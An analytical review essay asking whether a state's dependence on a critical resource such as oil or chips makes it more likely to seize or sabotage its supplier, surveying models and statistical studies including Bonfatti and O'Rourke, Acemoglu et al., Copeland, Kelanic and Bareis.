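# Does dependence on a critical resource predict seizure or sabotage of its supplier?

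## What the claim says and how to test it

A state or firm depends on a supplier when it could replace what the supplier provides, such as oil, water, electricity or chips, only slowly and at great cost. Writers on war and trade have long warned that customers may attack a supplier if they fear losing their supply. This warning once concerned mostly oil fields and rivers, but it now also covers Taiwan's chip factories and the power supply of AI data centres.

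The attack can take two forms, seizure and sabotage. Seizure means taking control of a supplier or its assets without consent, by force or by law. After Japan lost its American oil in 1941, it went to war and occupied the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. In 2025, the Dutch government used a statute to take control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. Sabotage means deliberately damaging a supplier's assets or operations without taking control of them. Iraqi troops did this in 1991 when they set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells as they withdrew. Iraq had plenty of its own oil, so this example is not evidence that dependence leads to sabotage.

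After the oil shocks of the 1970s, scholars in the 1980s expected wars over the main oil-exporting regions. Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, cites a 1981 article with a title about whether 1984 would be like 1914, and answers that markets have settled most competition for oil since 1945. Homer-Dixon (1994), in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, put forward the similar hypothesis that states would fight over shrinking supplies of any resource they could physically control, including clean water and good farmland. The worry has returned with the spread of export controls. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns that dominant suppliers may restrict access on purpose, and cites an OECD count in which the number of vital inputs under export restrictions has risen fivefold since 2009. Each restriction can become a cut-off, meaning the loss of a supply or a credible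 threat of it, and each cut-off is a chance to test the claim.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence has four measurable parts: how much of the input comes from outside, how concentrated its sources are, how easily it can be substituted, and how long replacement takes. Trade statistics measure the first two fairly well but provide much less information about substitution and replacement time.

*Growing asymmetry*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, uses a typical measure based on trade statistics. It counts a country as dependent on a product when the country's imports of the product are at least twice its exports, one supplier provides at least 30% of those imports, and the product's worldwide exports score at least 0.25 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the sellers' squared market shares, so it is 1 for a single seller, 0.25 for four equal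 sellers, and 0.52 for one seller with 70% and three with 10% each.

Economists at the European Commission use a related method. *DG GROW's Supply Chain Analytics Hub* (Arjona, Connell and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of more than 5,000 imported products, which found 204 with high concentration of foreign sources, scarcity within the EU and little scope for domestic substitution. China was the leading source of 64 of them and accounted for more than half of their value. Nearly 20% of the 204 fell into the highest risk class for a "single point of failure", which means that a few countries make the product and many others buy from them. The list includes rare earth metals and permanent magnets, but also surgical gloves, which nobody expects countries to fight over. Part of the problem is the test for substitution. Ulgen's *Geopolitics of EU Economic Security* describes it as limited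 domestic production or limited short-term substitutability, but a country that makes none of a product may still find another foreign seller within a week.

*Quantifying Strategic Dependence* (Consonni and Magerman, 2026) shows how much substitution affects which products a buyer depends on. It uses detailed EU trade data for 2002 to 2021 to estimate how readily buyers switch between source countries and between varieties of a product. Its index multiplies a product's share in total spending by the response of the price level in its industry to a rise in the product's import price. An index of 0.01 would mean that a 10% rise in the import price raises the cost of living by 0.1%. Petroleum oils, liquefied natural gas, iron ores and some basic metals ranked highest. Only four of the top 30 products counted as strategic under the European Commission's 2021 indicator. Many textiles and foods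 with concentrated sources mattered little because buyers could easily switch.

This is a better measure of dependence than an import share, but it measures the effect of small price rises rather than a cut-off. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution above 1 between source countries, so buyers can do without any one country at some finite cost. It also weights by spending, which makes most of the raw materials that the EU classes as critical appear minor. A cheap part whose absence stops an assembly line would also appear minor, even though a government might panic over losing it.

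Time is the hardest part to measure. World Commerce Review's *The next steps for European economic security* says that substitutability is difficult to measure over time and across products. Stocks also matter. Two states may import the same share of their oil and each need two years to find a new source, but a state with eighteen months of oil in storage can negotiate while a state with one month cannot.

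*Interdependence in World Politics* (Keohane and Nye, 2012) is the classic treatment of time and alternatives. It defines *sensitivity* as a state's liability to costs from outside before it has changed its policies, and *vulnerability* as its liability to costs that remain after it has changed them. In a hypothetical example, two countries each import 35% of their petroleum. A price rise affects both equally at first, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. In a second example, one country is more sensitive than its neighbours but less vulnerable. It suffers more when the shock arrives, but it adopts a new energy policy and soon reduces its costs almost to nothing, while its neighbours' costs continue.

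A high import share by itself suggests only sensitivity. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye hold that this figure does not establish vulnerability unless we also know how much time and money a substitute would take. The supplier's alternatives matter too. When the Soviet Union bought American grain in the early 1970s, American food prices jumped, which showed that the American economy was sensitive. But if the sales had stopped, the United States could have stored the grain or given it away as food aid, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

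The claim that dependence leads to attack concerns vulnerability, because a customer that can switch suppliers within a month has little reason to fight. Keohane and Nye accept that a vulnerable state may turn to force, especially if its trading position is weak and its military is strong. They mention American hints of force in 1975, when new oil boycotts seemed possible. But they also call a military strategy "an act of desperation" in many contemporary situations. Vulnerability therefore gives states a motive to attack, but we need evidence to determine how often they act on it.

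### Who attacks, and what they attack

Oil fields, dams and factories have many kinds of enemy, and most have nothing to do with dependence.

- **The dependent customer** needs the input and attacks to secure it or to end a cut-off.
- **A rival producer** sells the same input and gains when a competitor's output stops or passes into its own hands.
- **An enemy of the supplier** wants to take away the supplier's income or weaken it in a war.
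- **An enemy of the customer** strikes the supply because the customer will feel the loss, as German submarines did when they sank tankers on their way to Britain.
- **A strong state that does not need the input** may want the revenue, a new government in the supplier's capital, or a say over who else can buy.

Only an attack by the dependent customer supports the claim. A customer may also be the supplier's enemy over territory or ideology, and then it takes evidence about its motives to tell whether it attacked because of its dependence or because of the other dispute.

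Studies of whether oil attracts attack can mislead if they leave out who the attacker was. Colgan examines militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and petrostates, which he defines as states whose net oil exports bring in at least 10% of national income. Between 1945 and 2001, petrostates were the defenders in such disputes at a rate 30% above that of other states, and the aggressors at a rate 94% above. The higher defender rate is consistent with oil attracting attack, but disputes between producers, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, raise both rates without any importer attacking. The 30% figure therefore doesn't establish a firm minimum for attacks by states that needed the oil.

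A further distinction is between assets that produce an input and assets that withhold it. This distinction is this report's own reasoning, whereas the earlier definitions come from published work, and its usefulness has to be tested against the cases. A producing asset, such as a well, a fab, a power station or a working pipeline, makes the input or carries it to the customer. A withholding asset, such as an upstream dam with its gates shut or a closed valve, keeps the input from the customer. Its owner is often a gatekeeper, a party that does not produce the input but can stop its passage.

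A customer that destroys a chip factory destroys its own supply. It gains from seizing the factory only if it takes it intact and can keep it running. Destroying a dam does release water to a customer downstream, though the water may arrive as a flood and leave nothing stored for the dry season. We would therefore expect dependent customers to seize assets that produce the resource and, if they sabotage anything, to sabotage assets that hold it back. If a dependent customer is suspected of destroying a well, the first question is what it stood to gain, since it would have lost supply.

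A customer that has permanently lost its supply loses nothing more if the fab is destroyed, and may even gain if the fab still serves a rival. Its motive is then to hurt another customer, since the attack does nothing to restore its own supply. Many modern cut-offs are also imposed by government order. A customer facing an export ban has no physical barrier to destroy, so it has to get the government to lift the ban, by bargaining or by threats.

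### What a prediction requires

Dependence predicts attack if dependent customers attack their suppliers at a higher rate than comparable states that do not depend on them. To test this, a researcher has to start with the states that depended on an outside source, or those that suffered a cut-off, and count how many attacked and how many did not. Much of the literature selects cases by outcome instead. Colgan complains that most arguments for wars over resources begin with a set of wars in regions that produced some oil. Such a list leaves out Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Nigeria, which exported a great deal of oil for half a century in relative peace with other states.

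This error is called selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome. Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economic development. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept their trade unions weak, and had concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on the same scale. Variation in repression was associated with 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia, but only 7% across the larger set, where the slope ran slightly the other way. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed their unions. Geddes adds that such a simple test cannot refute the hypothesis, since other factors might hide a real effect, but the original five countries could never have established it.

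Homer-Dixon's research group picked cases in which scarcity and violence had both appeared. Cases chosen by outcome in this way can show how scarcity might lead to violence, but not how often it does.

A dyad is a pair of states, and a dyad-year is one pair observed for one year. Suppose a researcher has sorted 11,000 dyad-years by whether one state depended on the other for a critical input.

| Invented data | Attacks | No attack | Dyad-years | Rate |
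|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 4 | 996 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Not dependent | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng 2001) defines three quantities. *Absolute risk* is the probability of the event under given conditions, here 0.4% a year for dependent pairs. *Relative risk* is that probability divided by the probability under a baseline condition, here 0.4% / 0.1% = 4. The *first difference* is the first probability minus the baseline probability, here 0.3 percentage points. The paper recommends reporting both underlying probabilities where possible. The table shows why, since "Dependence makes attack four times as likely" and "996 dependent dyad-years in 1,000 pass without an attack" both describe its data correctly.

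Ten of the 14 attacks came from states that did not depend on their target, so dependence would seem irrelevant to someone who looked only at the attacks. That would be the opposite error from the one Geddes criticises in other scholars. The link appears only when the table includes the years without attacks. The link is also fragile. If a historian showed that one of the four dependent attackers had acted for some other reason, the relative risk would fall from four to three. If dependence made no difference, four or more of the 14 attacks would still fall in the dependent group by chance about 3% of the time.

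The length of the period also matters. If the risk stayed at 0.4% a year and each year were independent, a dependent pair would have a roughly 10% chance of at least one attack in 25 years, compared with 2.5% for other pairs. A government planning a long-lived factory might reasonably care about that, even though a forecaster who predicted "no attack" every year would almost always be right.

Wars are rare in real data. Of the 303,814 dyad-years (one pair of countries in one year) that King and Zeng assembled since the Second World War, 1,042, or 0.34%, were at war. They show that a researcher can still start from the wars, provided the study adds a random sample of peaceful pairs and a statistical correction restores the true proportions. The two samples must not differ in some hidden way. As a warning, they describe a study that compares liver-cancer patients from a hospital with healthy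 people from the whole country, which confuses the causes of cancer with the habit of seeing a doctor. A study that searches the archives for an oil motive in every war, but never checks the oil imports of pairs at peace, has the same flaw.

The hardest part of the test is choosing comparable pairs of states. Most pairs have almost no contact with each other (King and Zeng mention Burkina Faso and St. Lucia), and nearly any trading relationship will look dangerous compared with those. Large importers are often great powers, which fight more than other states anyway, and this would exaggerate the effect of dependence. States may also prefer to buy critical inputs from friends, which would hide the effect. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias are often about the choice of comparison group. To isolate the effect of a cut-off, for instance,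 one must compare the states that were cut off with states that depended just as heavily but kept receiving supplies.

*Interstate resource conflicts* (Bareis, 2024) comes close to the right design. It covers pairs of states from 1962 to 2010, identifies which state started a militarized dispute, and compares dependence on outside resources with the diversity of a state's supply network. Its regression uses fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between the units under study, such as distance. But militarized disputes are a broader category than seizure or sabotage of a supplier, since they can begin over a border or a fishing boat. The data also leave out seizures by statute and explosions that nobody has traced to a state. Such studies can establish whether dependent states use or threaten force more often, but whether those states targeted the supplier's resources has to be checked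 case by case.

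## Models of when a dependent state attacks

A state that fears its supplier will cut it off can attack the supplier, or it can keep trading and accept the risk. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this choice. They mostly agree that dependence can lead to war, but they disagree about what other conditions are necessary.

### A threshold for attack

The formula below is this report's own and is much simpler than the published models. V is the value to the customer of a secure supply, and r is the chance that trade continues if the customer does nothing. A cut-off leaves the customer with nothing, so doing nothing is worth rV on average. An attack ends trade, succeeds with probability p, and costs C whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, a share s of the supplier's output survives the capture. The attack is therefore worth psV − C, and it pays only if this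 is more than rV. Dividing by V gives the condition:

r < ps − C/V

With V = 100, p = 0.7, s = 0.8 and C = 30, the threshold is 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26. The customer gains by attacking only if it estimates the chance of continued trade at below 26%.

Greater dependence means a larger V. The table shows how the threshold changes as V grows, first with 80% of output surviving capture and then with 30%.

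| Value of secure supply (V) | Threshold if s = 0.8 | Threshold if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | attack never pays | attack never pays |
| 100 | 0.26 | attack never pays |
| 300 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Upper limit | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The threshold never rises above ps, however large V becomes. A customer that needs oil more gains more from both capturing it and buying it, so a larger V only makes the cost of war matter less. Dependence alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to attack. On the numbers in the middle column, even a state that would collapse without foreign oil has no reason to attack if it thinks trade is 60% likely to continue. The table also holds C fixed, which favours the claim that dependence leads to attack, because a supplier with more valuable output can usually afford a stronger defence.

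The formula leaves out bargaining and third parties, which the published models cover better. It also assumes that a cut-off is total. If smuggling, stocks and other sellers preserve a fifth of the supply's value, and V is again 100, the threshold falls from 0.26 to 0.075. If they preserve more than 26%, attacking is the worse choice even when the cut-off is certain.

Another omission is the option to wait. If the customer could attack just as effectively after a cut-off, it should always wait, because trade might continue. Attacking early makes sense only for a state that expects to be weaker later. Suppose its chance of victory would fall from 0.7 to 0.6 once the cut-off came. A late attack would still be worth 18, against 26 for an early one, and the threshold for attacking early would drop to about 0.10. The threshold returns to 0.26 only if a late attack would be worthless. A model of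 early attack therefore has to explain why the customer's military position is getting worse.

### Fear of a wartime blockade

*Growth, Import Dependence, and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2018) models an industrial leader, a follower that is catching up with it, and a resource-rich region that sells raw materials but makes no decisions. In each period, the leader and the follower have to divide a "pie", which stands for whatever they dispute. Both first choose the size of their armies. The leader then either starts a war or offers the follower a share of the current pie, and the follower accepts the offer or fights. A country's chance of winning equals its share of the two armies combined. The winner takes the current pie and all future ones, minus a part that the war destroys.

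War wastes resources, so the two sides should be able to find a deal that both prefer. In the threshold formula, too, attack is worth only 26 to the customer even if a cut-off is certain, so the supplier could keep the peace with any reliable deal worth more than that. The difficulty is making the deal reliable. Bonfatti and O'Rourke build on work by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which states can divide current resources but cannot commit to a division of future ones. A country that expects to become much weaker would need compensation now for everything it will lose later. If that compensation exceeds all the resources currently available, no offer can prevent war.

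In most models of this kind, the leader attacks to stop the follower while it still can. Bonfatti and O'Rourke get the same result when the leader cannot blockade the follower. In that case, the follower never starts a war, because it gains by waiting.

A blockade can reverse this. In the model, armies and consumer goods both need industrial inputs and raw materials in fixed proportions. As the follower industrialises, its industry grows faster than its domestic supply of raw materials, so it must import the difference. If war would stop those imports, the follower can only build an army that its domestic materials can support. Its chance of winning then varies with the square root of the product of its domestic raw materials and the size of its industry relative to the leader's. In an invented example, the follower's industry doubles relative to the leader's while the stakes stay the same.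 If its domestic raw materials fall by 40%, its chance of winning rises by about 10%. If they fall by 60%, its chance of winning drops by about 11%.

A follower may decide to fight now because its chance of winning is falling, or because a later blockade would hurt its consumers more than an early one. The second motive can be enough even if the follower's relative military power is constant or growing. Neither motive guarantees war. The model still allows peace when dependence grows faster than industry, if the changes are small enough for the leader to compensate the follower.

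The follower can also attack the resource-rich region. Bonfatti and O'Rourke assume that this conquest is free, always succeeds, and leaves the follower paying the old price for its materials. The follower's only gain is that the leader can no longer blockade those materials. If a blockade were impossible, the follower would never invade. So in this model, the follower invades its supplier because of a threat from a third country, the leader, which controls the sea. The supplier has done nothing to cause the attack and, under the model's assumptions, cannot prevent it.

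The invasion may satisfy the follower and avert a war with the leader. But if the follower is also catching up quickly, the invasion may instead provoke the leader to attack, and the follower may invade even though it foresees this. The leader could also keep the peace by giving up its ability to blockade. It will consider this only if the follower's dependence is growing fast but the follower's economy is not. If the follower is catching up fast, a leader that couldn't blockade would itself want war, so it prefers to keep that ability.

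Bonfatti and O'Rourke think that their model fits Japan's attack in 1941 better than any other case. It fits Japan's long search for self-sufficiency well, but it fits the final trigger less well, because the leader in the model blockades only once war has started, while the United States cut off Japan's oil in peacetime. The model also assumes that conquest is free, which was not true for Japan. As they acknowledge, Japan's war in China, an attempt to escape dependence, was expensive and increased Japan's need for Western raw materials.

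Bonfatti and O'Rourke do not test the model statistically because they consider wars between leading powers too rare. Some peaceful cases support the model. The United States, which had plentiful raw materials and was impossible to blockade, overtook Britain without attacking it. China is harder to place because its imports of raw materials have grown for decades, yet it has not attacked its trading partners. In a short summary of the article, Bonfatti and O'Rourke argue that China has more reason than the United States to fear growing vulnerability while the US Navy controls the maritime chokepoints. The model is compatible with both that fear and the peace so far, so it describes a possible mechanism well but is a poor tool for forecasting.

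### A resource that is running out

In the model just described, dependence grows because the customer industrialises. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) instead models a resource that becomes scarcer. A resource-poor country buys from a resource-rich country with a finite stock. In each period the buyer chooses how much to spend on arms and whether to invade, and the two countries trade if it does not. If the buyer invades, it gets a fraction of the remaining stock and the rest is lost. The fraction grows with the buyer's arms.

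The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if this figure is below 1. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, halving the quantity on sale quadruples the price, so buyers spend twice as much on half as much of the resource. A successful invasion ends these payments. In the simplest case, where enough arms guarantee capture of the whole stock, the advantage of war over peace is the present value of all future payments to the seller minus the cost of the arms. Those payments are proportional to e^(1 − 1/σ), where e is the remaining stock and σ is the elasticity. Halving the stock therefore doubles the payments when σ is 0.5 but cuts them by about 30% when σ is 2.

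Oil seems to belong in the first group. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.1 for its short-run elasticity and report that long-run estimates are higher but still below 1.

In the first version of the model, many small firms own the stock and take the market price as given. If demand is inelastic and the buyer can capture a large enough share of the remaining stock, war is certain. If that share is too small, peace is permanent. Likewise, in the threshold formula, a low s can rule out attack at any level of dependence.

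The firms make the problem worse because none of them considers that its own sales bring scarcity closer and so add to the buyer's reasons to invade. If they expect an invasion, they sell as much as possible before they lose their stock, which brings the invasion forward. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". War breaks out at once unless the speed of extraction is limited, in which case firms extract at full capacity until the invasion. This happens even if war would be ruinous for the seller's country, because no single firm can prevent the war.

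In the second version of the model, the seller's government controls price and quantity, so it can do more to prevent war. It sees how heavily the buyer has armed, then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can slow extraction and offer the buyer terms as good as conquest. When demand is inelastic, this always prevents war if the seller would lose more from war than the present value of the buyer's future arms spending, assuming the buyer spends the most it could choose to.

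But government control can also cause a war that competitive firms would have avoided. The government cannot commit to good terms for next year, so the buyer has to keep arming to get them. The seller in effect pays for those arms through the terms it offers. If that cost grows large enough and war would not hurt the seller too badly, the seller prefers to let war happen. The model therefore does not imply that state oil companies or producer cartels generally make attack more likely or less likely.

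In one worked extension, with the stock per buyer held constant, each buyer spends more on arms as the number of buyers grows. This spending is proportional to (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of buyers. The fraction is 1/2 for two buyers and 9/10 for ten. Much of this arming is aimed at other buyers. A state may have no trouble buying oil and still arm over it because it expects others to fight for it.

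The argument holds only if the stock is finite and demand stays inelastic for as long as the stock lasts. High prices give buyers a reason to find substitutes, and if they succeed, the bill may stop growing and the incentive for war may shrink. Producers can keep making electricity and chips, so there is no fixed stock to exhaust. For such inputs, a sudden political cut-off is a more plausible danger than slow depletion.

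The main historical example also fits the model less well than the paper suggests. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru between 1879 and 1884 and won control of valuable deposits of nitrates, which were used in fertiliser and explosives. But Chile had a nitrate industry of its own and wanted the deposits for their revenue, so it was a rival producer. Nitrate income later made up about 48% of the Chilean government's revenue. The evidence for inelastic demand comes from Britain, whose farmers were reluctant to switch to other fertilisers. Britain was much closer to the dependent buyer in the model, and it stayed out of the war.

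A closer example dates from the eighth century BC, when Assyria controlled Phoenicia and banned the export of its timber to Egypt, which relied on Lebanese cedar for temples and funerals. Egypt then supported rebellions against Assyria in Palestine. If it did so because of the ban, Egypt was using force, through others, against the state that had cut off its supply. Little evidence of Egypt's motives survives, and Egypt had other reasons to want a weaker Assyria.

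### Expectations of trade and remedies short of conquest

Leaders' beliefs about their trading partners play little part in either model. Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, makes them central in his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War*. He starts from a long-running dispute. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace because war would destroy its benefits, while realists hold that it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. Reviewing the book in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), Snyder finds considerable evidence for both views.

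Copeland argues that each view holds under different expectations about trade. He measures dependence by everything a state would lose if trade stopped, including the cost of rebuilding its economy to manage without it. A highly dependent state that expects trade to continue has much to lose from war. If it expects to lose access, the same dependence gives it a reason to attack while it is still strong. In the threshold formula, with V at 100, attacking is worth 26 whether a state puts r at 0.9 or 0.1, but doing nothing is worth 90 in the first case and 10 in the second.

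States' actions also affect expectations. A state that worries about access may try to bring suppliers and markets under its influence, which can alarm its partners into restricting trade and so confirm the original fear. Copeland calls this the trade–security dilemma. It suggests that r isn't fixed, because a government's own preparations may lower it.

Copeland tests the theory on the history of great-power relations. According to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine on foreign policy, he finds that interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of 40 periods. This is evidence that leaders took trade seriously, but the sample includes only periods in which great powers came into conflict, so it doesn't show how often dependent states attack. Interdependence can also help cause a conflict without the dependent state attacking its supplier. Leaders' expectations about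 trade are hard to measure independently of the outcome, because a historian who knows that war followed may give too much weight to their gloomy remarks.

Hu (2021), in a Chinese review of Copeland's book, notes that Copeland assumes states put security first, ahead of welfare, social cohesion or honour. Leaders who care more about prosperity or staying in office could respond differently to the same trade prospects. Bonfatti and O'Rourke instead see their advantage over Copeland in explaining pessimism about trade, which their model derives from growth and the leading country's power to blockade, while Copeland takes expectations mainly as given.

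A state with poor expectations has options other than war. Rosemary Kelanic's 2020 book *Black Gold and Blackmail* explains how great powers choose among them in the case of oil. *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021) sets out the book's argument and several objections. Kelanic describes three strategies a state can use before a crisis. Self-sufficiency means measures at home, such as stockpiles, synthetic fuel and support for domestic wells. Indirect control means keeping oil in friendly hands through alliances and military support for producers, and direct control means conquest.

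The choice depends on what Kelanic calls coercive vulnerability, which grows with the gap between a state's oil needs and its own production, and with how easily an enemy could interrupt its imports. Some strategies are much more expensive than others, so a state adopts a more expensive one only when it is vulnerable enough to need it. A state with a small gap relies on self-sufficiency, a moderately vulnerable one looks for friendly producers, and only a highly vulnerable one tries conquest. On this account, dependence often affects policy, usually by leading a state to build a stockpile or form an alliance.

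Anand Toprani, a historian of oil strategy, objects that states often follow several of these strategies at once. Kelanic replies that the theory allows this, and that states put most of their effort into the highest strategy their vulnerability warrants. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because someone has to decide which of a state's oil policies counts as its main effort. Emma Ashford objects that the book says little about the years after 1973, when producers' relations with their oil changed fundamentally. Kelanic concedes that later cases would have helped, but notes that governments are slow to release the records. Most of the evidence that vulnerability leads to conquest therefore comes from a period when great powers still had empires, and it may overstate how readily a modern state would attempt conquest.

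### Whether conquest pays

Even a very vulnerable state has reason to conquer its supplier only if it can use what it captures. Richard Rosecrance argued in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that conquest had become a worse route to prosperity than trade. A territorial state tries to acquire resources by expanding, while a trading state specialises and buys what it lacks. In his account, modern weapons and popular resistance had made expansion more expensive, while open markets let states buy resources cheaply. West Germany and Japan became rich after 1945 with less territory than they had controlled during the war.

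This argument is strong as long as markets stay open. In the formula, Rosecrance describes a world where C is high and r is close to 1. The argument is weaker for a state that faces an embargo, since it can't rely on trade if nobody will sell to it. Despite their differences, Rosecrance and Copeland both make peace depend on access to trade.

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman found that ruthless occupiers had extracted a great deal from modern industrial societies, as Germany did in western Europe during the Second World War and the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe afterwards. This challenged the other half of the argument, the assumption by many writers that such societies were too complex to run by force. Modern economies produce much more than people need to survive, and roads, records and telephones help an occupier's police as much as anyone else. People who depend on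 wages and food deliveries usually keep working under occupation.

Stephen Brooks replied, in a 1999 article and later in his book *Producing Security*, that the economy has changed since Liberman's cases. Multinational firms now spread production over many countries, so an invader who takes one country captures only some stages of production. Foreign investors can withdraw, and skilled workers can leave or stop coming up with ideas. Central control also tends to damage the innovation that makes an advanced economy valuable. Brooks limits the argument to advanced economies and accepts that conquest may still be profitable where wealth comes from natural resources.

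Liberman and Brooks mostly ask whether an occupied economy yields more than it costs. A dependent customer might accept an overall loss to secure one input it cannot do without, so what matters is how much of that input would survive. An oil field can produce under guard with a limited number of engineers. Even so, Emily Meierding, whose book Karam and colleagues also discuss, argues that the difficulties of invading, occupying, gaining foreign acceptance and attracting investment deter states from seizing even oil. A factory that needs foreign machines, spare parts and software may produce almost nothing. The factory case corresponds to the right-hand column of the earlier table, where s is 0.3 and the customer attacks only if V is very large and it has almost given up on trade.

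The dispute therefore matters most for advanced manufacturing, where Brooks has the better case. The occupiers Liberman studied took over economies that could keep running largely on supplies from their own territory or the occupier's. Where production now depends heavily on supplies from other countries, an attacker can still use force to deny an input to others but is unlikely to secure it for itself.

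### Powerful protectors

In most of the models so far, the supplier has no protector. Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin (2022) add one in *Third-Party Interest, Resource Value, and the Likelihood of Conflict*. A resource holder gives a powerful third party access to its resource. A predator, which may be a neighbouring state or a rebel group, decides whether to attack. The third party then decides whether to intervene, and if it does, the holder keeps control. The cost of war is uncertain, so the model predicts a probability of conflict.

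A more valuable resource attracts the predator, but it also gives the third party more reason to intervene. When the value is low, the third party will probably stay out, so a rise in value makes attack more likely. When the value is high, intervention is so likely that a further rise makes attack less likely. In a hypothetical case where the value runs from 0 to 100 and the percentage chance of intervention equals the value, the predator's expected prize is 16 at a value of 20, 25 at 50, and 16 at 80.

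Protection has an equally large effect in the threshold formula. If a third party would reverse half of all successful conquests, p falls from 0.7 to 0.35. With the other variables at their original values, an attack is worth 28 − 30 = −2, so it is no longer worthwhile even if a cut-off is certain.

In the fuller version of the model, the third party can commit in advance to either side. Resource income makes the holder stronger, and the third party prefers a strong ally, so it tends to side with the holder when the resource is valuable. The probability of conflict still rises and then falls if the third party's gain from access grows fast enough compared with the holder's strength. This condition is easier to meet if the third party can use its intervention to demand better terms. A protected supplier may therefore keep its oil fields but lose some of the income from them.

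Battiston and colleagues find the predicted pattern in data on oil and conflict from 1950 to 1999. It is especially strong in countries exposed to American military influence, which they measure by the number of American defence personnel in a country and its arms imports from the United States. They call the evidence suggestive, and the pattern could also arise because oil-rich governments can afford better armies of their own. The data also combine civil wars with disputes between states, which means many of the attackers were not customers of those they attacked.

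The protector's identity is more relevant to the claim about dependence. Battiston and colleagues chose the United States because it was a net importer of oil in almost all of those years. They found much weaker results for the Soviet Union, which was mostly a net exporter. In their model, the powerful customer is ready to use force because it needs the oil, but it does so to defend the supplier.

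## Statistical studies of disputes between states

Most statistical studies of resources and conflict test whether states that own oil fight more than others, and very few look at states that have to buy it. Bareis comes closest to testing the claim about dependence. The better-known studies of oil fields and oil exporters show what else can link oil to conflict.

### Dependence on few suppliers

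Bareis mainly argues that an importer's security depends more on how many suppliers it has than on how much it imports. A state that loses one of ten suppliers can usually buy more from the other nine, but a state that loses one of two may be unable to make up the shortfall. A dependent state should therefore be more likely to use force when it has few suppliers. In the threshold formula, extra suppliers raise r, the chance that trade continues.

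Bareis's data on who started disputes between 1962 and 2010 cover only "politically relevant" pairs of states, meaning neighbours and pairs that include a major power. This leaves out most pairs that had almost no chance of fighting. Bareis uses oil trade data to estimate how much each state relied on foreign oil. The same data show how many suppliers it had, how evenly its imports were divided among them, how well connected those suppliers were, and how few trading links separated the state from every other exporter. Each year's disputes are compared with the previous year's trade, so a dispute cannot have caused the trade pattern it is compared with.

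The central result concerns how dependence and the number of suppliers combine. With D for dependence and N for the number of suppliers, the model includes the terms

b₁D + b₂N + b₃DN

These terms add to the log-odds of a dispute, where the odds are the chance that a dispute happens divided by the chance that it does not. One more unit of dependence changes the log-odds by b₁ + b₃N, so its effect can vary with the number of suppliers, N. In a 2018 doctoral thesis on the same question, Bareis reported that b₁ is positive and b₃ is negative, both significant at the 1% level, while b₂ is insignificant. The 2024 article has the same pattern. If b₁ were 0.6 and b₃ were −0.05, both invented values, an extra unit of dependence would multiply the odds of starting a dispute by 1.65 for a state with two suppliers and by 1.11 for a state with ten, and would not change the odds for a state with twelve.

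Dependence by itself predicts much less. In the thesis, reliance on foreign oil, measured without regard to the number of suppliers, has a significant effect under only one of several ways of identifying the attacker. The total volume of oil imports is no better a predictor. As Bareis gradually shifts the measure from the number of suppliers towards total volume, the result weakens and then disappears. The result is strongest when imports are divided evenly among suppliers, so that no single supplier could do great damage by stopping its sales. In the article's main model, a short path to other exporters reduces the effect of dependence, but having well-connected suppliers does not.

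The size of the effect is harder to state because Bareis gives figures only for a simpler model, which looks at single states instead of pairs, leaves out the fixed effects, and includes the number of suppliers but not dependence. In that model, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of suppliers lowers the likelihood of conflict by about 2.5%, and moving from the 5th to the 95th lowers it by about 5.5%. The gap between major and minor powers is about 4%. These figures come without a margin of error, and the wording doesn't make clear whether they are percentage points or relative changes. With a 2.5% reduction, a state's yearly risk of 10% would fall to 7.5% if the figure is in percentage points, but only to 9.75% if it is a relative change.

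The main model also cannot show how often dependent states fight. Its fixed effects compare each pair of states with itself over time, so a logistic model of this kind in effect excludes pairs that never had a dispute. The estimate therefore comes from pairs that fought or threatened each other at least once, and leaves out any customer and supplier that traded peacefully for the whole period.

Several checks in the thesis limit what the result can support. The combined effect of dependence and suppliers loses significance when Bareis compares pairs of states within the same year without also comparing each pair to its own past. It remains significant when the model makes both comparisons. This suggests that a dependent state becomes more likely to start disputes as its own range of suppliers narrows. There is less evidence that dependent states with few suppliers start more disputes than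 other states do. Bareis has good reason to prefer the comparison over time, since it removes lasting differences between pairs, but claims about dependence usually concern differences between states.

The effect also appears only after 1990. Bareis suggests that reliable world markets, which give importers an alternative to force, are fairly recent. This is possible, but the earlier period includes the oil embargo of 1973 and the price shock of 1979, when importers had unusually good reason to fear for their supply. If that fear leads states to fight, it ought to show up in those years. Splitting the data leaves fewer disputes in each period, so the earlier result may be imprecise.

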